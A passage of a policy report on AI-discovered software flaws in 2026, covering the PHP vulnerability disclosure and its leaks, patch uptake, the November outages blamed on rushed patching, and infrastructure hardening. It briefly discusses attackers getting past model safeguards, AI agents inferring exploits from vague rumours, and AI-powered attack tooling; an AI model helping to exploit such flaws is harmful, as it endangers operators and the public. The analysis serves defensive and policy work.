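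Opponents would prefer to keep the review voluntary and have companies share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* quotes the head of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, supporting the order's voluntary approach. This would be the better choice if companies cooperated and officials made no threats, but after June 2026 it is hard to count on officials to refrain from threats.

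The United States could also lose customers by blocking releases. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that recent restrictions threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A 13-day delay is unlikely to have much of either effect, but a customer who has lost access overnight may want a second supplier. An American veto also wouldn't apply to Chinese models like Kimi K3, so it could give defenders a few extra months at most.

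A government that blocks a model also keeps it from defenders, unless it lets the developer continue a restricted release. The best design would probably allow that release, and would end the block on a fixed date unless officials could show a court that a specific danger remained. It would also require officials to report any flaws they found to the companies that could fix them. The executive order already provides for trusted partners and a clearinghouse, but it does not require the NSA to share anything with them.

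## The PHP flaws of 2026: two months of private repair

On 21 October 2026 the NSA urged organisations to install a repair for two flaws in PHP, or to take vulnerable systems offline if they could not patch them promptly, according to The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026). PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers, and about 70% of websites use it. The flaws, which others had found, could let a stranger take over a server without a password.

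A small group had known about the flaws since August and kept them secret while it wrote the fix. The flaws were in web servers, not in pumps or circuit breakers, but hospitals and governments depend on web servers, and some firewalls that protect other networks also contain PHP.

### Two years of delay, then ten weeks of work

In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing the problems it revealed, a developer noticed signs of a deeper fault. The security team worked on several possible repairs but feared the consequences of publishing a wrong one, and the work stalled and restarted for months, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる* (2026) adds that nobody had yet shown how to attack the fault, so clearer problems took priority. Each possible repair also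 had drawbacks, such as forcing other people to change their add-ons.

The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, called the delay a "structural failure". Its executive director, Elizabeth Barron, is its only full-time employee and works with 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026).

At the Foundation's request, the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a working attack based on the old fault, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, started its own search on 19 August and reported its findings five days later, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*.

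Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been generally available since 9 July. An attacker who got past its safeguards could have used the same model, so the defenders were ahead mainly because they looked first. Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol but gave more credit to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to TRT Haber's *PHP, sunucuları tehdit eden iki kritik güvenlik açığını gidermek için güncelleme yayımladı*.

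Once someone had demonstrated an attack, the repair became the Foundation's top priority. Publication came 71 days after the first report, within the 90 days that Project Zero allows. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) attributes that time to major changes in PHP's engine. AI tools helped check reports and group those with the same cause, but people made every decision and worked on every patch. Since July the team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

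Tom's Hardware mentions the objection that without AI nobody might ever have learned to exploit the fault, which would have made it effectively harmless. That may have been true in 2024, but by the summer of 2026 leaving the fault alone would have meant hoping that no attacker asked a similar model the same question. Secrecy was valuable during those ten weeks because operators had no fix to install. Publishing the details in August would have helped attackers and left most website owners with little to do except shut down their sites.

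### How the secret came out

The Foundation planned to publish the repair on 22 October. The table gives the main events, with times in UTC. Most of the times for 20 and 21 October come from the Foundation's account, as summarised in Fastly's *PHP2Shell*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the first flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz reports its findings |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further way to attack |
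| 17 October | Someone tries to use the flaws against an Amazon decoy server |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers circulate online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces an urgent release and moves it forward a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Further attempts reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard releases repaired software early |
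| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP publishes the repair |
| 21 October | The NSA issues its advisory |
| 26 October | CISA confirms that attackers are using the flaws |
| 30 October | Attacks on Check Point's security gateways begin |
| 19 November | PHP repairs 18 more flaws |

Amazon discovered the 17 October attempt only when it searched old records on the day of the release, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that it did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. All the known leaks came after the attempt. Someone in the group may have disclosed the flaws, or the attacker may have found them independently, as others had in August.

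One of the first leaks happened by accident when a self-employed consultant posted the reference numbers on a web forum to alert other administrators. The consultant later apologised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant's contact had said there was no embargo (an agreement to keep the flaws secret until a set time), and that person's own contact had said the same. The most important condition, secrecy, was lost as the news passed through at least two people.

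Chainguard deliberately released the repair early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, believed that attackers were already exploiting the flaws, but others in the group disputed his evidence, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*. If attackers already had a working method, delaying the repair helped only them, but if they did not, the early release gave them six hours to study the repair while most users still had nothing to install. Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws before Chainguard acted, but could not tell whether they would have worked on real systems.

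### From a published repair to a repaired server

Website operators had 18 and a half hours between the official warning and the repair. The warning did not describe the flaws or identify the affected PHP versions. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised administrators to list every place they ran PHP, find out who was responsible for updating it, and schedule maintenance for shortly after the release. In Japan, where the prime minister posted a warning on social media, the repair arrived at 23:00 and many engineers worked through the night.

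Some organisations took their websites down rather than wait. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* reports that Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland and the Czech Republic took down some government sites. An opinion article in Mint adds Canada and the United Kingdom. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its own guidance on the flaws, so people lost those instructions. Taking a site down works immediately and needs no patch, but people lose the service.

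The best public figures on the repairs come from Censys, a company that scans the internet. The table uses its counts as reported in DonanımHaber's *PHP açıkları Türkiye'yi de vurdu* (2026), IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*, Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) and Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). The first row is the second day's total minus the number Censys had added in the preceding 24 hours.

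| Time since the release | Services that moved to a repaired version | Services still on a vulnerable version | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 day | 0.7 million | No figure | 2% |
| About 2 days | 7.9 million | No figure | 19% |
| 5 days | 9.9 million | 32.4 million | 23% |
| 9 days | 12.4 million | 29.6 million | 30% |
| 4 weeks | No figure | More than half of over 50 million | Less than half |

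These figures probably understate the repairs, because scans lag behind events and some suppliers repair an old version of PHP without changing its version number. More than half of all PHP services hide their version, so Censys could not classify them. One server can also count as several services.

The pace fell from several million a day to about 346,000 in the 24 hours before Monday 26 October, which were mostly a Sunday, then rose to an average of about 600,000 over the next four days. Old software was a more lasting obstacle. About 24 million of the 43 million services that disclosed their version ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which the PHP project no longer issues finished updates. It made an exception for three of these versions and published corrected source code, which owners would have to build and install themselves. Of the roughly 20 million services on supported versions, 11 million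 were safe within five days.

Secrecy could do little to speed this up, because giving the repair to the owners of millions of servers would be the same as publishing it. If each organisation that knows the secret independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 18% with 20 organisations and 87% with 200.

This problem has a partial solution, because a few companies stand between attackers and many websites. Linux suppliers received the patches in advance, according to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), and could have updates ready for their users. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many sites, helped prepare protections before publication, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. A hospital that ran its own outdated server without such a filter gained nothing from these preparations until the repair was released, and may not have benefited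 even then.

OpenAI wants to make this arrangement routine. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes its proposal. Maintainers would confirm and repair a flaw, then tell organisations that protect many users, and then tell governments and a wider circle of suppliers and operators. After publication, the group would keep helping people install the repair. Maintainers would decide who hears early based on whom an organisation protects, how long it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. They would also reconsider the timetable after a leak or an attack, a rule that might have settled the dispute with Chainguard sooner.

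OpenAI also asks whether operators who have lost administrative access to their own systems should be allowed to repair them by exploiting a flaw. It would eventually like permanent scanning of the whole internet that either warns a site's owner or patches the system. This could reach abandoned servers, but an automatic update can break a working website, and somebody would have to be responsible for the damage.

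### Many attempts, few known break-ins

Cloudflare's chief executive said the company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Not all such traffic is hostile. Fastly examined about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and about a third were labeled by their senders as defensive checks.

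Successful attacks were harder to find. Sophos reported one but withdrew the claim on 22 October, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Palo Alto Networks' security team, Unit 42, also retracted its statement that attackers had used the flaws to enter a European government agency. Five days after the release, SC Media wrote in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that it knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real victim, although a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on a decoy he had made easy to exploit.

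Break-ins then began to come to light. Hackers linked to China took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and are suspected of breaching a network affiliated with the US government. The attackers who targeted Check Point's gateways used destructive tools as well as backdoors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Others attacked Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. The owner of such a device may not know it contains PHP and usually has to wait for the manufacturer's update.

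After about three weeks, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat had been exaggerated. They pointed out that attackers found the flaws much harder to use on live systems than in a demonstration. The shutdowns and quick updates may also have helped keep the count low, and victims may have missed some intrusions.

The PaperCut attacker reached a first victim in less than four hours and went on to break into at least 395 organisations. With PHP, attackers tried immediately and in far greater numbers, but their first documented successes took days. Eurasia Review cautions that the PaperCut case does not show that attackers exploit every newly disclosed flaw within four hours, and the PHP case supports this. On the day of a release, an operator cannot tell whether attackers will need hours or days to exploit the flaw.

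Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, says most attackers used to wait for someone to publish a working method, but with AI they can now act within hours or even minutes of seeing a patch, according to DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı*. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's security blog cites an industry average of minus seven days, meaning attacks begin a week before the repair. A single very early attack can make such an average misleading. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the repair and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is minus seven days, even though operators had five days to patch nine of the ten.

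### When a rumour is enough

Secrecy also depends on how much an attacker needs to know to exploit a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer who found that his own AI agents could work out how to exploit a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have used the exploit well before the public patch was available.

A rumour helps because it narrows the search. If a program has 1,000 parts and the rumour points to ten of them, an agent can examine those ten 100 times with the effort of examining the whole program once. The rumour also suggests that there is something to find, so an attacker has reason to keep trying after a few failures. However, this is one maintainer's experience, and he knew the rumour was true. Attackers would also waste time on false rumours.

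The PHP leaks do not establish how often this happens. The reference numbers became public without technical details, and attack attempts reached Amazon's decoys about 11 hours later. By then, Calif's video had been circulating for six hours, and protective advice meant for a few infrastructure providers may also have leaked.

Under older secrecy agreements, maintainers could often say that a repair was coming if they kept the details secret. If a vague description is enough to find the flaw, they have to keep its general subject secret too, and telling anyone is riskier. Schneier also quotes Willison, who thinks existing embargo practices appear incompatible with such fast rediscovery. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published eight days after Calif's report, tells maintainers not to put a repair in public code before its release and to be careful with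 "vague teasers".

Project Zero's practice of naming the affected product within about a week of a report becomes riskier for the same reason. The name alone is little help in finding a flaw in a program as large as PHP, but it may be most of the help someone needs with a small program that does one job. The notice of 20 October left out the flaws and versions and still gave administrators useful work to do, so another commenter on Schneier's blog goes too far in arguing that a warning safe enough to issue would be too vague to be worth issuing.

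The maintainer whose agents found the flaw suggests developing repairs privately, releasing updates continuously, and having traffic-filtering companies block attacks until users have installed the updates. Fewer outsiders would be able to spot mistakes in a repair developed privately, and continuous releases suit a website better than a hospital that must test each update.

PHP handled a less dangerous flaw publicly. On 23 October it recommended changing one setting and said the repair would come with the next regular release. Attackers learned of the flaw at the same time as operators, but operators could protect themselves immediately. This approach works only when a simple change blocks the attack, and no such change fully protected against the two flaws repaired on 21 October. The promised repair arrived on 19 November with fixes for 17 other flaws. By then, more than half of the exposed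 PHP services had still not installed the October repairs.

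## The November 2026 outages: can infrastructure absorb the repairs?

Around the week of 12 to 17 November 2026, three weeks after the PHP repair, Microsoft 365, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and an internal NSA network all had outages, with no sign of an attack. Some officials' explanation was that AI models were finding so many flaws that organisations were breaking their own systems in the rush to fix them.

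### Five outages and what the operators said

The operators' explanations in the table come mainly from Gatz's *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks* (2026), UA.News (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

| Operator | Date | What stopped | Operator's explanation | Patch or upgrade involved? | Prompted by AI-found flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services, for about a day | An old software bug, rerouted traffic and reduced server capacity | Routine network changes | Microsoft denies any AI involvement |
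| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Departures nationwide, for over four hours | A new router that flooded an old network | Yes, a change from copper to fibre-optic lines | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Logins and transfers, for much of the day | A software bug in the bank's own systems | Not stated by the bank | Unconfirmed |
| Apple | 17 November, or 10 November in one account | iCloud mail, photos and sign-in | An unspecified internal update, or no explanation | Possibly an update | Unknown |
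| NSA | 17 November | NSANet, its classified internal network | "Temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance | Maintenance of an unspecified kind | Unconfirmed |

The Apple row is the least certain. The Los Angeles Times and UA.News date Apple's outage to 17 November, but Gatz describes one on the evening of 10 November, so there may have been two. Apple disclosed no cause for the 10 November outage.

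Microsoft gave the most detail. The servers that pass requests to its business services had contained a bug since July. In November the company rerouted some Teams traffic, which increased the load while fewer servers than usual were available. At one point more than 80% of the servers in the affected part of the network were unavailable. Microsoft said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack or AI interference. The bug could still have arrived in July with a security repair for a flaw that AI had found, but there is no evidence that it did.

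JPMorgan's explanation, a software bug, leaves more room for doubt because a security patch can itself contain a bug. In *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that advances in AI have led banks to patch their systems, which may cause "a glitch". He then mentioned JPMorgan and told Americans to think of the disruption as a vaccine. This comes close to blaming a patch, but Bessent was speaking on television and the bank mentioned only a bug. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, planned to check the bank's explanation, according to *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (HeadTopics, 2026).

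### What investigators learned about the ground stop

The aviation failure did the most damage and has received the most public scrutiny. On the afternoon of 13 November, the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a change from copper to fibre. The FAA's network began receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Aircraft already in the air landed safely.

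FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress a fuller account on 1 December. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), a technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, a fault in the main fibre line prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, which flooded the backup copper line with signals.

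Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators the next day that the router was sound but L3Harris had configured it in a way that sent messages in a loop, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's maker, Juniper, said the device had worked exactly as the installer configured it, according to HeadTopics' *FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Faces Lawmakers Over Historic Ground Stop*.

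Each of them had a reason to blame someone else, and the administration was also asking Congress for $50 billion to replace the old system. But their accounts can be reconciled, because a router can work exactly as configured and still flood a network if its settings don't suit the older router it connects to. Duffy has asked for an investigation, so the transport department's inspector general may settle who was at fault.

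The dispute hardly matters for the claim about AI, because none of the accounts involves a security patch. L3Harris was replacing the copper line because it was due to be discontinued. The worst outage of the week would probably have happened even if no AI model had ever found a flaw.

### Why the counts of cancelled flights differ

Published counts range from about 4,700 to more than 20,000. Early reports cited more than 4,700 from the tracking service FlightAware, according to *Why were thousands of US flights grounded?* (Patnaha, 2026). FlightAware's total for Friday had reached 9,132 by early Saturday, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. The total rose as airlines revised their schedules and FlightAware updated its records.

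The FAA's own figure for Friday was 12,462. Major airlines accounted for 9,082 of these, close to FlightAware's total. Much of the rest was probably private flying, because Bedford said the roughly 12,000 lost flights included private jets and general aviation (Yancey-Bragg, Garrison and colleagues, *More than 10K flight delayed, cancelled Saturday after FAA ground stop*).

ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026) also gave a figure of more than 12,500, but for Friday and Saturday together. FlightAware's 9,132 for Friday and its early count of 3,374 for Saturday add up to 12,506, so the match with the FAA's figure appears to be a coincidence.

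The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* gives a figure of more than 18,000 for three days, which probably includes the FAA's number for Friday. Adding Saturday's early count and the roughly 1,400 Sunday cancellations in Cartwright (2026), *FAA ground stop*, to that number gives about 17,200, and airlines cancelled more flights later that weekend. The Russian technology site iXBT attributes the highest figure, more than 20,000, to The Wall Street Journal. The Russian news site The Insider gives the same number for cancellations due to computer failures over the whole week, so it may also include flights lost to United Airlines' own technical problems on 16 November. None of these figures measures how many cancellations the ground stop caused, because airlines would have cancelled some of the flights anyway.

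### Did AI-found flaws cause the outages?

Some headlines combined different claims that officials had made. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told reporters that many organisations were patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems. The next day he told a House committee that there was so far no indication that the outages were related. Both statements can be true, because separate organisations can each break something while updating it.

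Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed "new technology" that organisations were putting "on top of really old computer systems". His explanation fits the FAA's router well, but it could be true even if AI had found no flaws.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the stronger claim that AI was finding flaws so fast that organisations had to patch them immediately, "often all at once", on systems that could not cope. He called his assessment preliminary and said the incidents still needed investigation.

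The strongest evidence for Warner's view comes from a closed briefing. The Washington Sun reported that banking executives and NSA representatives had told Congress that patches for AI-found flaws were behind the outages. Tangermann (2026) retold the story in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, a headline that suggests AI broke the systems. According to the report, people broke them while trying to fix flaws that AI had found. The congressional official quoted in support was relaying what others had said.

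The briefing is reasonable evidence about JPMorgan and NSANet, since bankers and NSA staff are well placed to know what happened at a bank or at the NSA. They know much less about Microsoft's servers or a router in Arkansas, where the operators' accounts are more detailed and point to other causes, so the briefing is poor evidence about the week as a whole. Even at the NSA, "scheduled" maintenance doesn't sound like a rush, though a scheduled session can still include too many patches. A bank also has a reason to attribute an outage to diligent security work, which looks better than an ordinary mistake.

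T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in a week were "statistically improbable" as a coincidence, and suspected a common supplier, update or other dependency. How improbable they were depends on how many organisations are prominent enough to make such a list. If there are 50, and each has a serious outage at random once a year on average, a week with five or more outages would occur about once in six years. If there are 100, it would occur two or three times a year.

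Doubling the failure rate has the same effect as doubling the number of organisations. If rushed patching made each of the 50 fail twice as often, bad weeks would go from one every six years to two or three a year, even if the organisations had no supplier or update in common. The cluster is therefore some evidence that outages have become more frequent. The evidence is weaker because reporters look harder for outages after a nationwide ground stop. In the same week, a 40-minute problem at the National Weather Service made the news.

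The evidence that operators are under pressure is better. The security firm Qualys found that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as the previous November. Someone at a major bank told reporters that the bank was rushing to deal with a wave of patches. Warner is probably right about the strain on operators, but nobody has publicly shown that it caused any of the five outages.

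### How a correct repair can bring a system down

A patch can remove a flaw, contain no mistakes of its own, and still stop the system it protects. The maker tests the patch on common equipment and settings but cannot test every combination that customers use. Ten components have 45 possible pairs, and 100 have 4,950.

Past success with a change is limited evidence that it is safe. The FAA's network had used the same Juniper routers at least 68 times in the change from copper to fibre without any known trouble, but 68 successes in a row cannot rule out a failure rate of around 4%. Those installations may also have had working fibre lines, in which case they would not have shown what happens when the line is faulty.

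Old equipment leaves less room for error. The FAA still sends some radar and voice signals over copper telephone lines, and the flood of messages overwhelmed the older parts of the network. Duffy said the newer equipment had kept working. Replacing the old parts would make the next repair safer, but each replacement is a change that can go wrong, as happened in El Dorado.

Staff can also misjudge how far a failure will spread. When senators asked Duffy why the work had taken place on a busy Friday afternoon, he replied that his department had expected such a remote site to have little or no effect on national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*.

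Making many changes at once increases the chance that at least one will fail. If each patch independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an outage, an operator that installed 60 would have a 6% chance of at least one outage, and one that installed 1,200 would have a 70% chance. The real difference should be smaller, because companies bundle many repairs into one update and no customer uses every Microsoft product. But large batches also make failures harder to diagnose, because staff have to work out which of, say, 50 changes caused the problem, and the cause may be two changes that are harmless separately.

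Installing patches can also use up spare capacity. Operators often take servers out of service to update them, so the remaining servers carry more traffic. Microsoft has not blamed its outage on this, but it lost most of the servers in one part of its network after load rose and fewer servers were available.

The simplest remedy is to undo the change, but this is not always possible. An update may convert stored data into a form that the old version cannot read, or the old equipment may be gone. Undoing a security patch also brings back the flaw, and attackers may already have studied the patch. L3Harris stabilised the FAA's network by blocking the sites in El Dorado and in Amarillo, Texas, where a similar router had been installed three weeks earlier. A hospital that has patched its only patient-records system can't cut that system off so easily.

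### When many operators share a supplier

Microsoft's outage spread widely because banks, hospitals and governments all use Microsoft 365. The British government confirmed that the outage had affected the public sector, though critical services continued. JPMorgan's problems also affected payments through Zelle, which moves money between customers of different American banks. Customers of Bank of America and Wells Fargo complained too, but it is unclear whether those banks had failures of their own.

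Suppose that 1,000 water utilities each install an update separately, with a 1% chance of failure. About ten will fail, and neighbouring utilities can lend them staff or equipment. If one supplier instead updates all the utilities together, with the same 1% chance of failure, usually none will fail, but one time in 100 all 1,000 will fail at once and no neighbour will be able to help. The average number of failures is the same, but the second arrangement is much more dangerous for a country.

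On the other hand, a good supplier is probably much less likely to fail than a small utility with one technician, and its customers get repairs even if they never look for them. Breaking up shared services could therefore leave more systems unpatched.

An operator may also depend on its supplier to find out what went wrong. L3Harris owns and runs the FAA's network, and Duffy complained that he could not get its records of the failed installation "because they own it". L3Harris says it gave full access and that FAA officials began reviewing the records the day after the outage. Almost three weeks later, the government and its contractor were still arguing about the evidence. Duffy wants another company to help monitor the network, but he warned that replacing L3Harris could introduce more risk.

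### What a deadline does to the choice

When a developer holds back a model, operators have a deadline for their repairs, either a date the developer sets or the point when their head start runs out. Some operators will have to choose between missing the deadline and installing repairs they have not tested properly. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, says emergency patches already go into core systems within hours, often without the full cycle of tests. The ground stop shows how much disruption one rushed change can cause, though the outages don't prove that installing repairs without full testing is the wrong choice.

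Suppose, using invented numbers, that a repair has a 2% chance of causing an outage if an operator installs it today and a 0.5% chance after two weeks of tests. Testing lowers the chance of an outage by 1.5 percentage points but leaves the flaw open for two weeks. If a break-in would do ten times as much damage as an outage, the operator should wait only if the chance of a break-in during those two weeks is below 0.15%. The answer therefore differs between machines. A pump controller with no internet connection may well meet that condition, but a public web server with a flaw that attackers are already using does not.

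The case against waiting has become stronger as attackers have become faster. On the day of the ground stop, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-powered tool, to automate attacks since August, and that some had gained high-level access in under three hours. An operator that spends two weeks on tests could finish its preparations long after attackers this fast have broken in. Bessent's vaccine comparison is also an argument for accepting some short-term disruption, although regulators test a vaccine before millions of people receive it.

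An outage is also usually easier to recover from than an intrusion. The FAA reopened the airspace the same evening, and JPMorgan's customers still had their money. An intruder can steal data, destroy equipment, or stay hidden and come back later. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked how much easier a targeted attack must be if a small human error can cause this much disruption. An operator that responds to the November outages by postponing every patch may avoid a short outage but leave itself open to a much more harmful intrusion.

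But most known flaws do not call for this kind of haste. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that of about 100,000 vulnerabilities made public in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. The true share is higher because some attacks go unnoticed, and AI may raise it further by making more flaws worth an attacker's time. Operators also cannot predict exactly which flaws attackers will choose. Even so, an operator that treats every patch as an emergency repeatedly takes the risk of a rushed change to fix flaws that may never be used against it.

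## What hardening before a release would require

An operator that cannot safely install a patch can often disconnect the vulnerable machine instead. Any plan to hold back a model until infrastructure is ready depends on this option, because a hold that required every pump controller to be fully patched might never end.

Two public warnings in 2026 set out much of the work. On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (2026), an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told business leaders that AI would soon transform cyberattacks: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They urged organisations to remove unnecessary connections, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, restrict who can log in, and practise responding to break-ins. They acknowledged that none of these measures was new.

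On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the text of the letter, assigns tasks to operators, security companies, governments and AI developers, but includes no dates, sums of money or way to check who has done what. The signatories listed in TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell the kind of defensive tools that the letter promotes. Much of a water utility's equipment cannot be patched without interrupting service, and the letter has only one sentence on such equipment, in which the signatories ask operators to apply other protections and verify them.

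### The developer's work

A developer should first measure how well its model attacks both well-defended networks and small, unmonitored ones. Outside testers should run these tests with the model's filters off, to learn what someone who stole the weights could do, and again with the filters on, to learn what a customer could do. The results would also help operators decide where to start. For example, if a model reliably takes over office networks, a utility should assume that attackers will take over its billing computers, and should start by cutting the links between those computers and its pumps.

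The signatories want developers to give defenders "significant funding", training, hands-on support and access to models. Advisers at the security firm IANS think the hard part is turning access into readiness, which takes trained staff and sound basic security (*AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap*, 2026). Access alone would therefore help small utilities less than having the developer give the makers of their controllers free use of the model and pay engineers to install the resulting fixes.

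Developers should confirm each flaw before they report it, and include a tested draft fix with the report. The backlog from Project Glasswing shows that a developer that only sends reports mostly lengthens the maintainers' queue. The report could also describe a temporary protection, such as a feature operators can switch off until the flaw is fixed. Eurasia Review recommends that software makers' public notices separate urgent temporary steps from the permanent fix, and help customers quickly tell whether the flaw affects them.

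After release, the developer has to keep watching for misuse. The signatories want AI agents to be traceable, so that it is clear who is responsible for what an agent does. Traceability would have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner in July, but it won't help much with open-weight models.

### Disconnecting equipment that nobody can patch

An attacker has to reach a device to exploit it. Blocking attackers' access therefore protects the device against flaws nobody has found yet, while a patch fixes only the flaws its maker knows about.

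Many old controllers carry out any command that arrives over their network without checking who sent it, so an intruder can operate even a fully patched one. Controllers that check the sender have been available since the early 2000s. But operators told CISA that upgrading a component to communicate securely can cost as much as the original component, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026). The operators found it easier to justify the cost of dividing a network into separate parts.

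ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, published the most detailed official instructions in July with CISA (2026), the FBI and other partners. An operator first identifies the minimum set of systems that keep its service running, the customers that others depend on, and how much water or power each of those customers needs. It then maps every connection to those systems, including contractors' remote access, and builds points where staff can cut those connections.

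The operator also plans the order in which to cut connections. In the guide's example, a fictional electricity company first stops home workers from reaching the control systems, then stops staff on its own premises from reaching them remotely. Next it cuts every link between the control systems and ordinary computers, then the less important links to other control networks, and finally all remaining connections. Managers agree in advance what will trigger each step, so nobody has to negotiate during an attack.

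Hidden dependencies can make an isolation plan fail. If pump controllers rely on the office network for logins or accurate clocks, disconnecting them from it may stop the pumps. ASD's ACSC therefore recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, since testing only some may miss a dependency. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan.

All of this requires a list of equipment, which even governments often lack. Federal auditors reported in September 2026 that only seven of 22 US agencies had fully met the rules for listing their networked control equipment and smart devices, two years after the deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo warned that listing equipment does not fix its weaknesses. He said attackers routinely get in through default passwords and obsolete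 software, and a technician can at least change the passwords while making the list.

Isolation addresses the most common of these routes better than the others. In a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 44% of respondents named devices reachable from the internet as a way attackers first got in, up from 33% a year earlier. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026) reports that 24% named removable media, such as USB drives and engineers' laptops, up from 15%. Isolation closes the first route but makes staff use removable media more, because they have to carry updates and files into the plant by hand. ASD's ACSC also warns that isolated systems fall behind on patches, and that the machines that check USB drives for malicious code may miss their own updates. Isolation therefore gives an operator time to make repairs but is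 a poor permanent substitute for them.

Some operators cannot disconnect completely because their sites are far apart and need a telephone company's lines to communicate. ASD's ACSC advises them to encrypt those links with dedicated equipment. Operators whose systems must stay online also need to be able to rebuild them quickly.

A plant that relies on AI in the cloud may have the same difficulty. In the SANS survey, 37% of organisations were using or testing AI for automation, production or process control. Of the systems already in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to the controls, mostly through a cloud connection, and another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in, and they want protections in place soon, before changing course becomes too expensive.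 If a utility lets its technician go because a cloud model regulates the chlorine, for example, it can no longer safely cut the connection. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends that control systems reject values outside the equipment's limits, restrict how fast an AI can change values, and require a person to approve changes that affect safety.

### Running a plant without its computers

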